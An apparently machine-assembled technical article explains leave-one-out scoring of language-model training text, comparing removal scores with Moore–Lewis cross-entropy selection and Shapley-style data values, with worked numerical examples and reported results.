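# Scoring training text by removing it: leave-one-out data pruning for language models

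## What it means to score a sentence by removing it

Leave-one-out data pruning is a way to decide which parts of a language model's training text to keep. A developer trains the model on all the text, trains it again with one piece missing, and compares how well the two models predict some other text. If the second model predicts worse, the missing piece was helping. The developer repeats this for every piece, deletes the ones that did not help, and trains on the rest, hoping to save computing time or get a better model.

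Statisticians used this idea before language models existed, to find the one data point that pulled a regression line away from all the others. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics in 1982.

### How a corpus shapes a model

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a decent model gives "blue" a fair chance and "refrigerator" almost none. The corpus, meaning the whole body of text the model trains on, needs no labeling because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next.

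A neural language model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The training program feeds the model a batch of text and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, measured in nats. A token given probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, a token given one chance in a hundred has 4.6, and a token given probability one has zero. The average surprisal over all tokens is the loss, and lower is better. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and takes the next batch.

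In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run took 9,536 steps, and each step used 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. A 25-token sentence makes up about a hundredth of one percent of such a batch. It changes the weights slightly at one step, and every later step builds on that change, so nobody can simply subtract the sentence from the finished model. To learn exactly what the sentence did, one has to train again without it.

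Older papers usually report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Jurafsky and Martin explain it with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 (a loss of 1.10 nats), because all three words are equally likely at every step. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 (0.64 nats) on the text "red red red red blue". Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that a lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a real task.

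The starting weights and the order of the text in a training run are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs on the same web corpus with the same recipe and eight different seeds. Five finished with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Even the five good runs differed by up to 0.04 nats in loss, although no text had been removed from any of them.

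### Three separate bodies of text

Pruning by removal requires two separate sets of text or tasks that the model never trains on. The developer uses the first, the evaluation set, to measure the effect of each removal. The second, the final test, plays no part in the scoring and is used to check whether the pruned corpus produced a better model.

The evaluation set must stay out of the corpus because a model gives an artificially high probability to sentences it has trained on. If evaluation text leaked into the corpus, the leaked copies would rank as the most valuable training text, and the scores would mostly measure copying.

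Jurafsky and Martin point out that anyone who repeatedly tests on the same data and keeps the changes that seem to help is unintentionally tuning the model to that data. Leave-one-out pruning does this by design, because it uses the evaluation set to decide whether to keep or delete each sentence. A corpus of a million sentences requires a million such decisions. Some sentences will look harmful only because of quirks in the evaluation set, and deleting them will lower the evaluation loss without improving the model, so the pruned model needs a final test on separate data.

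Large projects do keep this separation. *Olmo 3* (2025) built a suite of benchmarks to guide choices about data and training, and set aside four more to run only when the model was ready for release.

### The score and its sign

Write D for the corpus, i for one piece of it, and L(D) for the loss on the evaluation set after training on D. The removal score is

v(i) = L(D without i) − L(D)

Suppose a model trained on a small corpus of recipes reaches a loss of 3.200 nats on recipes it has not seen. The developer removes the sentence "Simmer the lentils for twenty-five minutes", retrains the model, and gets a loss of 3.203. The sentence's score is 3.203 − 3.200 = +0.003. The model predicts worse without the sentence, so the developer keeps it. The same change raises perplexity from 24.53 to 24.61. The developer then puts the sentence back, removes a garbled page footer, and retrains. The loss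 is 3.198 and the footer's score is −0.002, so the model predicts better without it. A score of zero means that the text made no measurable difference, and deleting it saves a little computing.

A positive score therefore means the text is helpful. Hammoudeh and Lowd subtract in the same order, but *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) takes the loss with the text minus the loss without it, which reverses every sign. Anyone comparing published scores has to check the order of subtraction first.

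The subtraction isolates the text's effect only if nothing else differs between the two runs. Speck and Shepard's paired runs shared a seed and had bit-identical weights through the first 199 steps, then diverged at a single row of a single batch.

### What counts as one piece of text

The removed piece can be any size. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a method for tracing a model's output to its training data at any level of detail. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) scores whole data sources by leaving out one at a time. Sentences and documents are intermediate sizes. Scoring smaller pieces lets a developer choose more precisely what to cut, but there are more of them to test and each has less effect on the model.

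Neural networks add a complication because they train on long sequences of fixed length rather than on individual sentences or documents. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the common procedure, called packing, in which a program joins short documents and splits long ones until every sequence holds exactly 2,048 tokens. Newer models use longer sequences, such as Olmo 3's 8,192 tokens. At that length, *Moby-Dick* is split into 35 fragments, according to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026).

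Suppose someone deletes a 25-token sentence from the novel's first page and repacks the corpus in the simplest way. Every later cut falls 25 tokens further on, so the remaining 34 fragments all begin at different words, and the shift continues into whatever text follows the novel. The sentence after the deleted one also has a new context. The retrained model is therefore affected by these changes as well as by the missing sentence, and the score combines their effects.

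How far removing a sentence disturbs the surrounding training text depends on how documents are packed into sequences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a best-fit method that combines documents to cut as few of them as possible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that joins and splits documents in the usual way, but moves the cut points of long documents on every pass through the corpus and stops the model from using one document as context for the next.

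Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by removing whole training sequences. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing model behaviour to training data, includes a test that removed one sequence from a batch of eight without replacing it, leaving seven in that batch and the later batches unchanged. Speck and Shepard instead replaced the removed sequence with a different one. This keeps the batch full, but it compares the effects of two texts rather than the effects of including and omitting one. Neither design gives a clean score for a single sentence inside a longer sequence.

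### Why anyone would want such a score

A developer deciding whether a text belongs in the corpus wants to know if the model would be worse without it. To compute the removal score, the developer trains the model without the text and measures how its performance changes. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* reasonably calls retraining of this kind the "most direct and conceptually faithful" way to value data. The usual methods of cleaning a corpus all use a substitute for this measurement.

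Hand-written rules are the oldest of them. C4, a widely used web corpus, includes only lines that ended in terminal punctuation. Freeburg points out that this rule removed headings, because they do not end in full stops. Nobody had decided that headings were bad for language models. A removal score would at least have estimated their value for training.

Deduplication deletes repeated documents, pages or passages. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, classifies it as a form of quality filtering. Deduplication doesn't help decide whether to keep a text that occurs only once.

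Most large corpora now also pass through a quality classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard recipe. The developer picks a small set of trusted text and trains a simple classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every page, and the developer keeps the top fraction. The score measures resemblance to the trusted text, which can be superficial. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They ran three well-known classifiers on both versions. Between 5 and just over 7 percent of the documents, depending on the classifier, failed as originally written but passed after the rewrite. *A Survey on Large Language Models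 with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers may also discard good text because it is in dialect or colloquial language.

Classifiers are still useful. They need little enough compute to run over an entire web crawl, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that the text they select raises scores on question-answering tasks. But in the same experiments, strict filtering with several of the trusted sets left the model worse at predicting the trusted text itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. Text that resembles good text therefore doesn't always help a model predict good text, and only the removal score measures that help directly.

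Scoring by removal can therefore, in principle, catch text that looks fine but does harm. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about where the US president lives. In the paper's diagram, a training sentence that puts the White House in Washington has a value of 0.91, and one that puts it in Tokyo has a value of −0.39. The two sentences are equally fluent, so a style filter would pass both. A true sentence about Einstein and general relativity gets 0.01 because it has no bearing on the question. The score measures how a text affects results on the evaluation set, not whether the text is true or well written. If a developer picks a narrow evaluation set, the scores will reflect only what that set tests.

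Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the method works for any kind of model, from word counts to neural networks, and that a layperson can understand it. Estimates that avoid retraining, such as influence functions, rely on assumptions about the model that often fail for neural networks. Removing the text and retraining avoids those assumptions but requires one extra training run for every text scored.

A removal score measures what a text contributes to a particular corpus under a particular training procedure and seed. Changing any of these can change the score, sometimes a great deal. For example, a sentence that is useful in a small corpus may add nothing to a large one.

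### One text, a set of texts, and new text

Developers want removal scores for more than one purpose, and these purposes are easy to confuse. A removal score measures how much one text adds to a model trained on all the others. That is the right quantity for judging how much the model depends on a given article, and a natural starting point for deciding what to pay its author.

Pruning requires choosing a set of texts to delete, and scores for individual texts are not enough to choose it. If a corpus states a fact twice, removing either statement may change nothing, so both score zero, and a developer who deletes every text that scores zero loses the fact. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same problem in a small classification task, where every point with a near neighbour gets a score of exactly zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that removal identifies examples that are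 necessary given all the rest, whereas pruning requires a smaller set that is sufficient by itself. Testing every candidate set is infeasible because the number of sets doubles with each text in the corpus.

A document outside the corpus has no removal score, so removal scores can't be used directly to choose text to add. One could train with each candidate document and measure the gain, but that takes a new run for every candidate. The scores of texts already in the corpus are an uncertain guide to that gain. For example, a lentil recipe may score well because it is the only one in the corpus, and a second may then add very little.

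## Exact removal scores in word-count language models

A program can subtract a sentence exactly from a unigram model, the simplest kind of language model, which nobody can do with a trained neural network. A unigram model ignores context and gives every word a probability equal to its share of the corpus. If "butter" accounts for 40 of a corpus's 10,000 words, the model predicts "butter" with a probability of 0.004 at every position. Training the model means counting words, so subtracting a sentence's words from the totals gives exactly the same table as recounting the corpus without that sentence. The removal score contains no training noise because counting involves no seed or batch order.

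Unigram models predict text badly, but their word counts are useful for sorting it. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) proposes word frequencies as a fast substitute for neural perplexity when cleaning web text for large models.

### Removal as subtraction

Write W for the number of words in the corpus and C(w) for the number of times the word w occurs in it. The sentence s has n words, and w occurs c(w) times among them. Researchers in this area usually call the evaluation set the target text, and p(w) is w's share of it. The loss after training on the whole corpus is

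L(D) = −Σ p(w) ln[C(w)/W]

and the loss after training without the sentence is

L(D without s) = −Σ p(w) ln[(C(w) − c(w))/(W − n)]

The shares p(w) add up to one, so subtracting the first line from the second gives

v(s) = Σ p(w) ln[C(w)/(C(w) − c(w))] − ln[W/(W − n)]

The sum is the harm from deleting the sentence. Its words become rarer in the corpus, so the model predicts them less well in the target text. Words missing from either the sentence or the target text contribute nothing, so scoring a sentence takes only a few table lookups. The last term is the benefit of deletion, and it depends only on the sentence's length. A unigram model's probabilities must add up to one, so every word in the corpus lowers the probability of all the others, and deleting n words reverses that effect. In *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, Axelrod (2017) derives the same two terms for adding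 a sentence instead of deleting one.

Suppose a 1,000-word corpus includes a ten-word sentence in which k different words each make up 2 percent of the target text and occur five times in the corpus, including once in this sentence. The sentence's other words never occur in the target text. Deleting the sentence raises the average loss per target word by 0.02 × ln(5/4) = 0.00446 nats for each of the k words, but lowers it by ln(1000/990) = 0.01005 nats because the corpus gets shorter. With k = 2 the score is 0.00893 − 0.01005 = −0.00112, so the model predicts the target text better without the sentence. With k = 3 the score is 0.01339 − 0.01005 = +0.00334, so the sentence should stay, even though seven of its ten words never occur in the target text.

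There is a simple way to see where the line falls. Let q(w) = C(w)/W be a word's share of the corpus. When the sentence holds only a small fraction of the corpus's copies of each word, the score is close to

v(s) ≈ (1/W) Σ [p(w)/q(w) − 1], summed over the n words of the sentence

A sentence therefore helps, roughly, if the ratio of each word's frequency in the target text to its frequency in the corpus averages more than 1 over the sentence. In the example, each useful word makes up 2 percent of the target and 0.5 percent of the corpus, a ratio of 4, and every other word has a ratio of 0. Two useful words in ten give an average of 0.8, which is too low, and three give 1.2.

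If the corpus contains every word of the target text, these approximate scores add up to zero over the whole corpus. Unless word frequencies in the corpus already match the target, some words must have ratios below one, and text made mostly of such words will score as harmful. This is a peculiarity of the unigram model, which has only one probability for each word, so a court report lowers the probability of "butter" everywhere. A neural network can use context to distinguish a recipe from a judgment, so court reports need not lower the probability of "butter" in recipes.

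The formula fails when a sentence contains the corpus's only copy of a word that the target text uses. Removing the sentence gives that word a probability of zero, which makes the score infinite. Enarvi and Kurimo (2013), in *Studies on Training Text Selection for Conversational Finnish Language Modeling*, found problems with both of the usual fixes. Skipping unknown words when computing perplexity makes perplexity rise as the model learns more words, because it has more words to predict. The other fix reserves some probability for a generic unknown word. Their Finnish web text contained so many word forms occurring only once that the generic word got far too much probability, and selection favoured text full of unknown words. They scored the text with a model of word pieces instead.

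### From articles to trigrams

Klakow (2000), in *Selecting articles from the language model training corpus*, used a log-likelihood criterion of this kind to fit a general corpus to a speech recognition task defined by a small target corpus. Selecting articles that suited the task cut perplexity by 32 percent (a drop of 0.39 nats in loss) and shrank the language model by a factor of three. The share of words outside the model's vocabulary also fell, from 4.2 to 2.7 percent. Deleting articles cannot add words to a corpus, so the vocabulary was presumably limited in size and drawn from the selected articles, where the task's words were more frequent.

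The arithmetic scales well. In *Modeling under-resourced languages for speech recognition*, Kurimo, Enarvi and colleagues implemented Klakow's criterion for tens of millions of text segments. Their program counts once how often the target text's vocabulary occurs in the whole corpus, then subtracts each segment's counts in turn. The running time grows with the number of segments times the number of different units in the target text.

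Longer contexts make exact removal harder. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, using counts of three-word sequences. Those counts can also be subtracted, but most possible sequences never occur in the corpus, so the model falls back on shorter contexts, using weights that also depend on the counts. Shinozaki, Kubota and colleagues (2011), in *Sentence Selection by Direct Likelihood Maximization for Language Model Adaptation*, subtracted trigram counts for a corpus of 25 million Japanese blog sentences in chunks of ten. They left out the fallback weights to save time, so their scores were approximate. This took about 250 hours of processor time, or roughly a third of a second per chunk.

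Shinozaki and colleagues also found a fault that the unigram formula shares. A word that never occurs in the target text adds nothing to the sum, so a sentence made entirely of such words always has a negative score. For example, if the target text is a sample of recipes that happens not to mention leeks, every mention of leeks in the corpus is treated as useless. They corrected for this by penalizing the removal of a chunk that holds most of the corpus's examples of a context the target text also uses.

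They tested the selected text in a speech recogniser and compared it with text chosen by a relevance score, which measured how well a model of the target predicted the text. On talks about everyday topics, the uncorrected removal score reduced word errors by 1.4 percent relative to using all the text, and the relevance score reduced them by 1.2 percent. On academic talks, which were less like the blogs, the reductions were 5.0 and 0.2 percent. The correction increased the removal score's reductions to 3.1 percent on everyday topics and 7.3 percent on academic talks. These results show that removal scores can do well against a relevance score, though the one tested here was weak.

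### Removal against relevance

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, compared Klakow's method with a better relevance score. They scored sentences from Gigaword, a corpus of 133 million English sentences and 3.4 billion tokens. The target was Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. They used about 48 million tokens from 1999 to 2008 for scoring and 2,000 sentences from January 2009 to test the resulting models.

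Relevance scores reverse the direction of a removal score. The developer trains a model on the target text and measures its loss, or cross-entropy, on each sentence of the corpus. The older practice was to keep the sentences with the lowest cross-entropy.

An example from Shinozaki and colleagues shows how scoring documents by their cross-entropy under the target model can favor the wrong one. The target text contains the word "a" seven times and the word "b" three times. One document in the corpus has the same counts, and another has nine of "a" and one of "b". The mismatched document gets the lower cross-entropy, 0.44 nats per word against 0.61, because it contains more of the most common word. Removal scores rank the two documents correctly. If the corpus consists of just these two, removing the first raises the loss on the target from 0.639 to 0.765, a score of +0.126. Removing the second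 lowers the loss to 0.611, a score of −0.028.

Moore and Lewis repaired the relevance score by adding a second model, trained on a random sample of the corpus. Their score for a sentence is

H_target(s) − H_corpus(s)

where each H is the sentence's cross-entropy per word under one of the models. A low score means that the sentence is more typical of the target than of the corpus. In the two-document example, with the whole corpus as the sample, the matching document scores −0.03 and the other +0.08, so this rule also picks the right one.

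They justify the rule with Bayes' theorem, assuming that Gigaword contains a hidden subset of text just like Europarl. The probability that a sentence belongs to this subset is proportional to the sentence's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the corpus model. The score is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of words in the sentence. Without the division by word count, the score depended mostly on sentence length, with a correlation of −0.92, and was hardly better than random choice at selecting text.

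For the cross-entropy difference, they trained two 4-gram models, which predict each word from the previous three, on about 48 million tokens each. That is cheap next to training on all of Gigaword. For Klakow's method they removed each sentence in turn from a unigram model of Gigaword and measured the change in the likelihood of the Europarl text. They then kept varying amounts of the best-scoring text under each rule and trained a final 4-gram model on it. The best results were:

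| Rule for keeping sentences | Share of Gigaword kept | Test perplexity | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 135 | 4.91 |
| Cross-entropy under the target model | 36% | 124 | 4.82 |
| Removal score from a unigram model | 21% | 111 | 4.71 |
| Difference of two cross-entropies | under 7% | 101 | 4.62 |

Cutting the corpus at random always raised perplexity, so the removal score did identify text worth deleting. Using it, a developer could discard four-fifths of Gigaword and get a better model of parliamentary speech. But selecting text by cross-entropy difference improved the model more while keeping a third as much text.

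The gap looks real. Each model had a slightly different vocabulary, which can distort perplexity, so Moore and Lewis recomputed the figures with a common vocabulary and got 110.8 and 101.9. They also chose the best cutoff using the same test sentences they reported results on. This makes all the methods look slightly better than they are, but it is unlikely to account for a difference of nine or ten points.

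### Why the exact score lost

The removal scores were exact for a unigram model, but the final model was a 4-gram model. A unigram model ignores word order. "I should like to thank the honourable Member for his question" consists mostly of words that any newspaper uses, but its phrases are common in Europarl, so training on it helps a 4-gram model predict parliamentary speech from three words of context. Moore and Lewis computed the cross-entropy difference with 4-gram models and the removal score with a unigram model, so their experiment changes both the scoring rule and the kind of model.

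The rules would still disagree if both used unigrams. The removal score depends roughly on the average of the ratios p(w)/q(w), and the cross-entropy difference on the average of their logarithms. A few words with very high ratios can greatly raise the first average, while a few words that are almost absent from the target can greatly lower the second. In the ten-word example with k = 3, the three useful words are enough for the removal score to keep the sentence. Suppose the target model, after some smoothing, makes each of the other seven words a tenth as probable as the corpus model does. The cross-entropy difference is then +1.20 nats per word, so that rule removes the sentence. Removing it makes a unigram model worse by 0.0033 nats. For a 4-gram model, removal may well be the better decision, since three useful words scattered among seven others supply few useful phrases.

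Klakow's method also scores every sentence against the full corpus and then deletes most of that corpus at once. Once four-fifths of Gigaword has been deleted, the counts used to compute the scores are out of date. If the corpus contains a sentence twice, the two copies' scores can be misleading even in a unigram model. The cross-entropy difference also doesn't account for what else has been selected, so this weakness alone doesn't explain why it performed better than Klakow's method.

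Kurimo and colleagues compared the two rules more fairly. They filtered Finnish and Estonian web conversations with each rule, using unigram models of word pieces for both, and trained 4-gram word models on the remaining text. They measured word error rate, the number of recognition errors as a percentage of the words spoken. In Finnish it was 55.6 percent with unfiltered text, 54.3 with the removal score and 54.4 with the cross-entropy difference. In Estonian the figures were 53.4, 52.7 and 53.2. The Finnish test had only 6,268 words, so the difference of 0.1 points between the two rules is about six words, too few to be meaningful. The Estonian test was four times as long, and the removal score's lead there is more believable, though the removal score kept 82 million words of training text and the cross-entropy difference kept only 39 million.

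So the removal score did at least as well as the other rule when both used the same kind of model. Its cruder scoring model is therefore a likely cause of its worse result on Gigaword. However, the studies also differ in that Kurimo and colleagues scored whole messages instead of sentences and had far less target text.

There is little evidence that removal scores from richer models work better. Enarvi and Kurimo compared unigram and bigram removal scores on 74 million words of Finnish web text, with 1,047 transcribed utterances as the target. Unigram scores kept 23 percent of the words and lowered the word error rate from 59.2 to 57.5 percent. Bigram scores, which take account of the preceding word, lowered it to 57.7 percent. Klakow had also found unigrams slightly better, and Kurimo and colleagues cite his explanation that models with longer contexts overfit a small target sample. Moore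 and Lewis had 48 million tokens of Europarl as their target, so the risk of overfitting would have been much smaller and a 4-gram removal score might have done well, but they did not try one.

Even the gain from unigram scores depended on what else was in the corpus. When Enarvi and Kurimo combined the web text with their existing Finnish corpora, filtering shrank the model to about a third of its size but barely changed the error rate, which was 55.7 percent with filtering and 55.6 percent without.

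The two rules are related. In *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, Grangier and Iter (2021) show that the cross-entropy difference estimates the logarithm of an importance weight, which is a text's probability in the target divided by its probability in the corpus. The ratio p(w)/q(w) in the unigram formula is the same weight for a single word. They also show that if the target model is the corpus model after one small training step on the target text, the difference is approximately proportional to a simplified gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing the text. A relevance score can therefore substitute for a removal score under those conditions. But Grangier and Iter note that this implies every text with a weight below one should harm the model, and experiments with neural models don't usually find that.

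Relevance scoring has its own faults. Axelrod points out that if the corpus and the target come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the sentences can't be ranked. The method also doesn't ensure that the chosen sentences together cover the target's vocabulary. This hardly mattered on Gigaword, where the best selection left 53 of 55,566 test tokens unknown, compared with 20 for the full corpus.

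Moore and Lewis measured only perplexity and left the effect on translation for later work. Axelrod, He and Gao (2011), in *Domain Adaptation via Pseudo In-Domain Data Selection*, tested that effect by selecting training text for a Chinese-to-English system from 12 million sentence pairs. Training on the full corpus gave a score of 40.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Selecting by the cross-entropy difference on the Chinese side gave 39.1 to 40.2, depending on how much text they kept. The older rule, plain cross-entropy, gave 40.7 to 42.2, although its selections had given higher perplexity. When they added the differences for the Chinese and English sides, they got 42.3 from 35,000 sentence pairs, a gain of 1.8 points over the full corpus with 0.3 percent of the text.

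## Why single-removal scores do not identify the best set to delete

Even exact removal scores would not justify deleting four-fifths of a corpus at once, as Moore and Lewis did with Gigaword, because each score measures the effect of deleting one text, not the combined effect of deleting many.

A developer can't try every subset, because N texts have 2^N subsets. Even if the number of deletions is fixed, there are still too many to test. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten sentences out of a hundred, and at one second per training run, testing them all would take about 550,000 years. Scoring the sentences one by one takes only 101 runs, one on the whole corpus and 100 that each leave out a different sentence.

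The developer then deletes the ten sentences with the lowest scores. This shortcut finds the best ten if deleting any group changes the loss by the sum of its members' scores. The actual change often differs from that sum, and the difference is the group's interaction.

### Copies and substitutes

Interactions appear even in a unigram model. Suppose the ten-word sentence from the earlier example occurs twice in the 1,000-word corpus. It has two useful words, each of which makes up 2 percent of the target text and occurs five times in the corpus, counting both copies. Deleting either copy alone gives the same score as before, −0.0011, so the model predicts better without it. A developer who deletes every text with a negative score will delete both. But the score for the pair is

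2 × 0.02 × ln(5/3) − ln(1000/980) = 0.02043 − 0.02020 = +0.0002

so the model predicts worse without them. The best choice is to delete one copy and keep the other, whose score rises to +0.0014 once it is alone.

The first deletion takes each useful word from five occurrences to four and cuts its probability by about a fifth. The second takes it from four to three and cuts its probability by about a quarter, while the benefit of a shorter corpus stays almost the same. When two sentences share a word that the target text uses, deleting both harms that word's probability by more than the sum of the separate harms. The effects of deleting sentences with no useful words in common are nearly additive.

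Deduplication would catch the two copies, but not two differently worded documents that contain the same fact. To compare such cases, researchers use a utility function U(S), the performance of a model trained on the set S. Higher values are better, and U is zero for a model with no training data. If utility is the reduction in loss, the removal score of document i is U(D) − U(D without i). Suppose the evaluation set is a single question, and U is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. The last row of the table gives each document's Shapley value, an average explained below.

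| | Either document teaches the fact | The fact requires both documents |
|---|---|---|
| Utility with one document | 1 | 0 |
| Utility with both | 1 | 1 |
| Removal score of each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

When either document is enough to teach the fact, both removal scores are zero, so the scores can't distinguish this pair from two worthless documents. Only the worthless pair can be safely deleted together. When the fact requires both documents, each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though only one fact can be lost. Two documents that teach separate facts also score 1 each, so the scores can't distinguish these cases either. A developer with room for only one document would save one fact if the documents teach separate facts, but none if the fact requires both.

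### Amplification and cancellation

Linear regression also allows interactions between data points to be calculated exactly. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for the group of data points whose removal most changes a chosen output, such as the prediction for a new case. Pruning looks for text that can be removed safely, but in both tasks, ranking points by their separate effects can fail to identify the best group to remove.

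The calculation depends on leverage, written h, which is how far the fitted line moves at a data point when that point's own measured value rises by one. A point far from all the others has high leverage. If the data include c identical copies of a point, then

(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

The ratio is always greater than c, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. For two copies with a leverage of 0.01 each, it is 2.02, so adding the separate effects is nearly right. With a leverage of 0.4 each, it is 6, because the line stays close to the remaining copy when only one is removed, so that removal changes little. When data is added, the same redundancy makes the sum of the separate effects too large instead of too small. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that adding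 two near-duplicates achieves about as much as adding one, so they correct their gradient-based estimates with a term for every pair of examples.

Another failure is cancellation, in which two points each raise a prediction when removed alone, but removing both raises it less than removing just one of them. Whether this can happen depends on cross-leverage, which is how far the line moves at one point when another point's measured value rises. Hu and colleagues show that ranking by exact single effects works if every cross-leverage is zero, but can fail if even one is non-zero. They chose the data and the test case to produce the failure, so the proof doesn't show how often ranking fails.

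Their experiments suggest that one-pass ranking goes wrong on ordinary data too. They compared it with an adaptive method, which removes the most influential point, refits the model, rescores the remaining points, and repeats. The tests used linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits. In all three tests, the adaptive method found groups with larger effects at every group size they tried.

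Adaptive deletion also gets the earlier examples right. After it removes one copy of the ten-word sentence, the other copy has a positive score, so deletion stops. Similarly, when two documents each teach the same fact, removing one raises the other's score from 0 to 1. But deleting ten sentences out of a hundred this way takes about 955 training runs instead of 101, because each deletion requires new scores for all the remaining sentences.

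Adaptive deletion can also start with the wrong text. Suppose two documents repeat the same error, either one is enough to teach it, and the error lowers utility by 1. A third document lowers utility by 0.1, and the developer may delete two documents. The two with the error each score zero, because removing one leaves the other, so adaptive deletion removes the third document first. The one remaining deletion can't get rid of the error, so utility rises by only 0.1, when deleting both documents with the error would have raised it by 1. Hu and colleagues prove that amplification can make the adaptive method fail in the same way in linear regression. They also cite a proof that a close variant of their problem is NP-hard, which means that probably no fast method works for every case.

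### Averaging over smaller sets

The Shapley value averages a text's contribution over sets of every size, not just the rest of the corpus. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. For training data, imagine shuffling the texts, adding them one at a time, retraining after each addition, and recording how much utility rises when text i arrives. The average over all possible orders is

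φ(i) = (1/N) × [m(i,0) + m(i,1) + … + m(i,N−1)]

where m(i,s) is the average gain from adding text i to a set of s other texts.

Two documents have the same Shapley values whether either one is enough to teach a fact or both are needed, although the two cases call for different deletions. A document's Shapley value is the utility it adds, averaged over every order in which the documents could be added to the corpus. If either document is enough, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. If both are needed, the second contributes 1. Each document comes first in half of the orders, so all the values are ½. Shapley values always add up to the utility of the whole corpus, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment. The removal scores in the table add up to 0 when either document is enough and 2 when both are needed, although both corpora have a utility of 1.

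Giving the set sizes unequal weights produces a family of related scores called semivalues. The removal score puts all the weight on s = N − 1. The Banzhaf value counts every subset equally, so most of its weight falls on sets containing about half the texts. Beta Shapley has two parameters that can shift the weight toward small or large sets.

Computing exact Shapley values for N data points generally requires the utility of all 2^N subsets. The usual estimate samples random orders of the points, but 500 orders of 200 points still require up to 100,000 training runs. Some newer methods estimate the values during a single training run, which takes much less computation but doesn't make a list of scores any more informative.

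Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, asked whether a list of per-example scores can show which of two training sets is better. They considered rules that pick a set using only the Shapley values. They scored each rule by adding its worst-case success rate when the first set is better to its worst-case success rate when the second is better. A coin flip scores ½ + ½ = 1. They proved that no rule can score more than 1 without some assumption about the utility function, and extended the result to removal scores and Banzhaf values.

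The Shapley calculation reduces the utilities of all 2^100 − 1 non-empty subsets of a hundred texts to 100 numbers, so many different utility functions produce the same list. In an example from the paper, three organisations hold data for a test that draws equally on topics A, B and C. In one version, each covers a single topic. In the other, the first two both cover A and B, and the third covers C. Every Shapley value is ⅓ in both versions. In the first version, any two datasets give a utility of ⅔, so it doesn't matter which pair the developer keeps. In the second, the first and third datasets together give 1, but the first and second give only ⅔. Removal scores do differ between the versions, since they are all ⅓ in the first and 0, 0 and ⅓ in the second. But a developer who deletes both datasets that score zero loses topics A and B.

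The theorem covers every conceivable utility function, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce. It shows that selecting by score needs a supporting assumption, and Wang and colleagues found two that are enough. One is that utility has the form

U(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of w(i) over the texts in S)

where each text has a fixed weight w(i) and f never decreases. Shapley values then pick the best set of any size. Exact removal scores do too if f always increases, since losing a heavier text then costs more. If f has flat stretches, as it does when utility records only whether an answer is right, deleting any one text may change nothing. The removal scores are then all zero, while the Shapley values can still differ.

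The other favourable case is a mixture of clean and corrupted data in which replacing a corrupted example with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the set. If there are k clean examples, the k examples with the highest Shapley values form a best set of that size. Exact removal scores also rank the clean examples first, apart from ties.

Experiments with logistic regression matched this theory. Wang and colleagues compared Shapley selection with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean datasets, Shapley selection did about as well as the average random subset, sometimes slightly worse, and far worse than the best one. After they flipped a large share of the labels, it matched or beat the best random subset. So the scores were useful for finding mislabelled examples, but not for choosing among correctly labelled ones. They measured performance on the same validation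 data they had used to compute the values. This should have favoured Shapley selection, which makes its poor results on clean data more convincing.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, measured how far this kind of ranking falls short of the best possible one. For eight small datasets, they calculated the order of adding examples that gives the highest average accuracy over all set sizes. The best existing method, which was random choice on one dataset, scored 8 to 24 percent below that optimum, depending on the dataset.

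### Scoring each question separately

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that real datasets and models don't produce arbitrary utility functions. They attribute the failures to scoring each text with a single number, even though texts have different strengths. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each evaluation example, with a utility of 1 if the model gets that example right. This takes no extra training, because the same runs already show which examples each model gets right.

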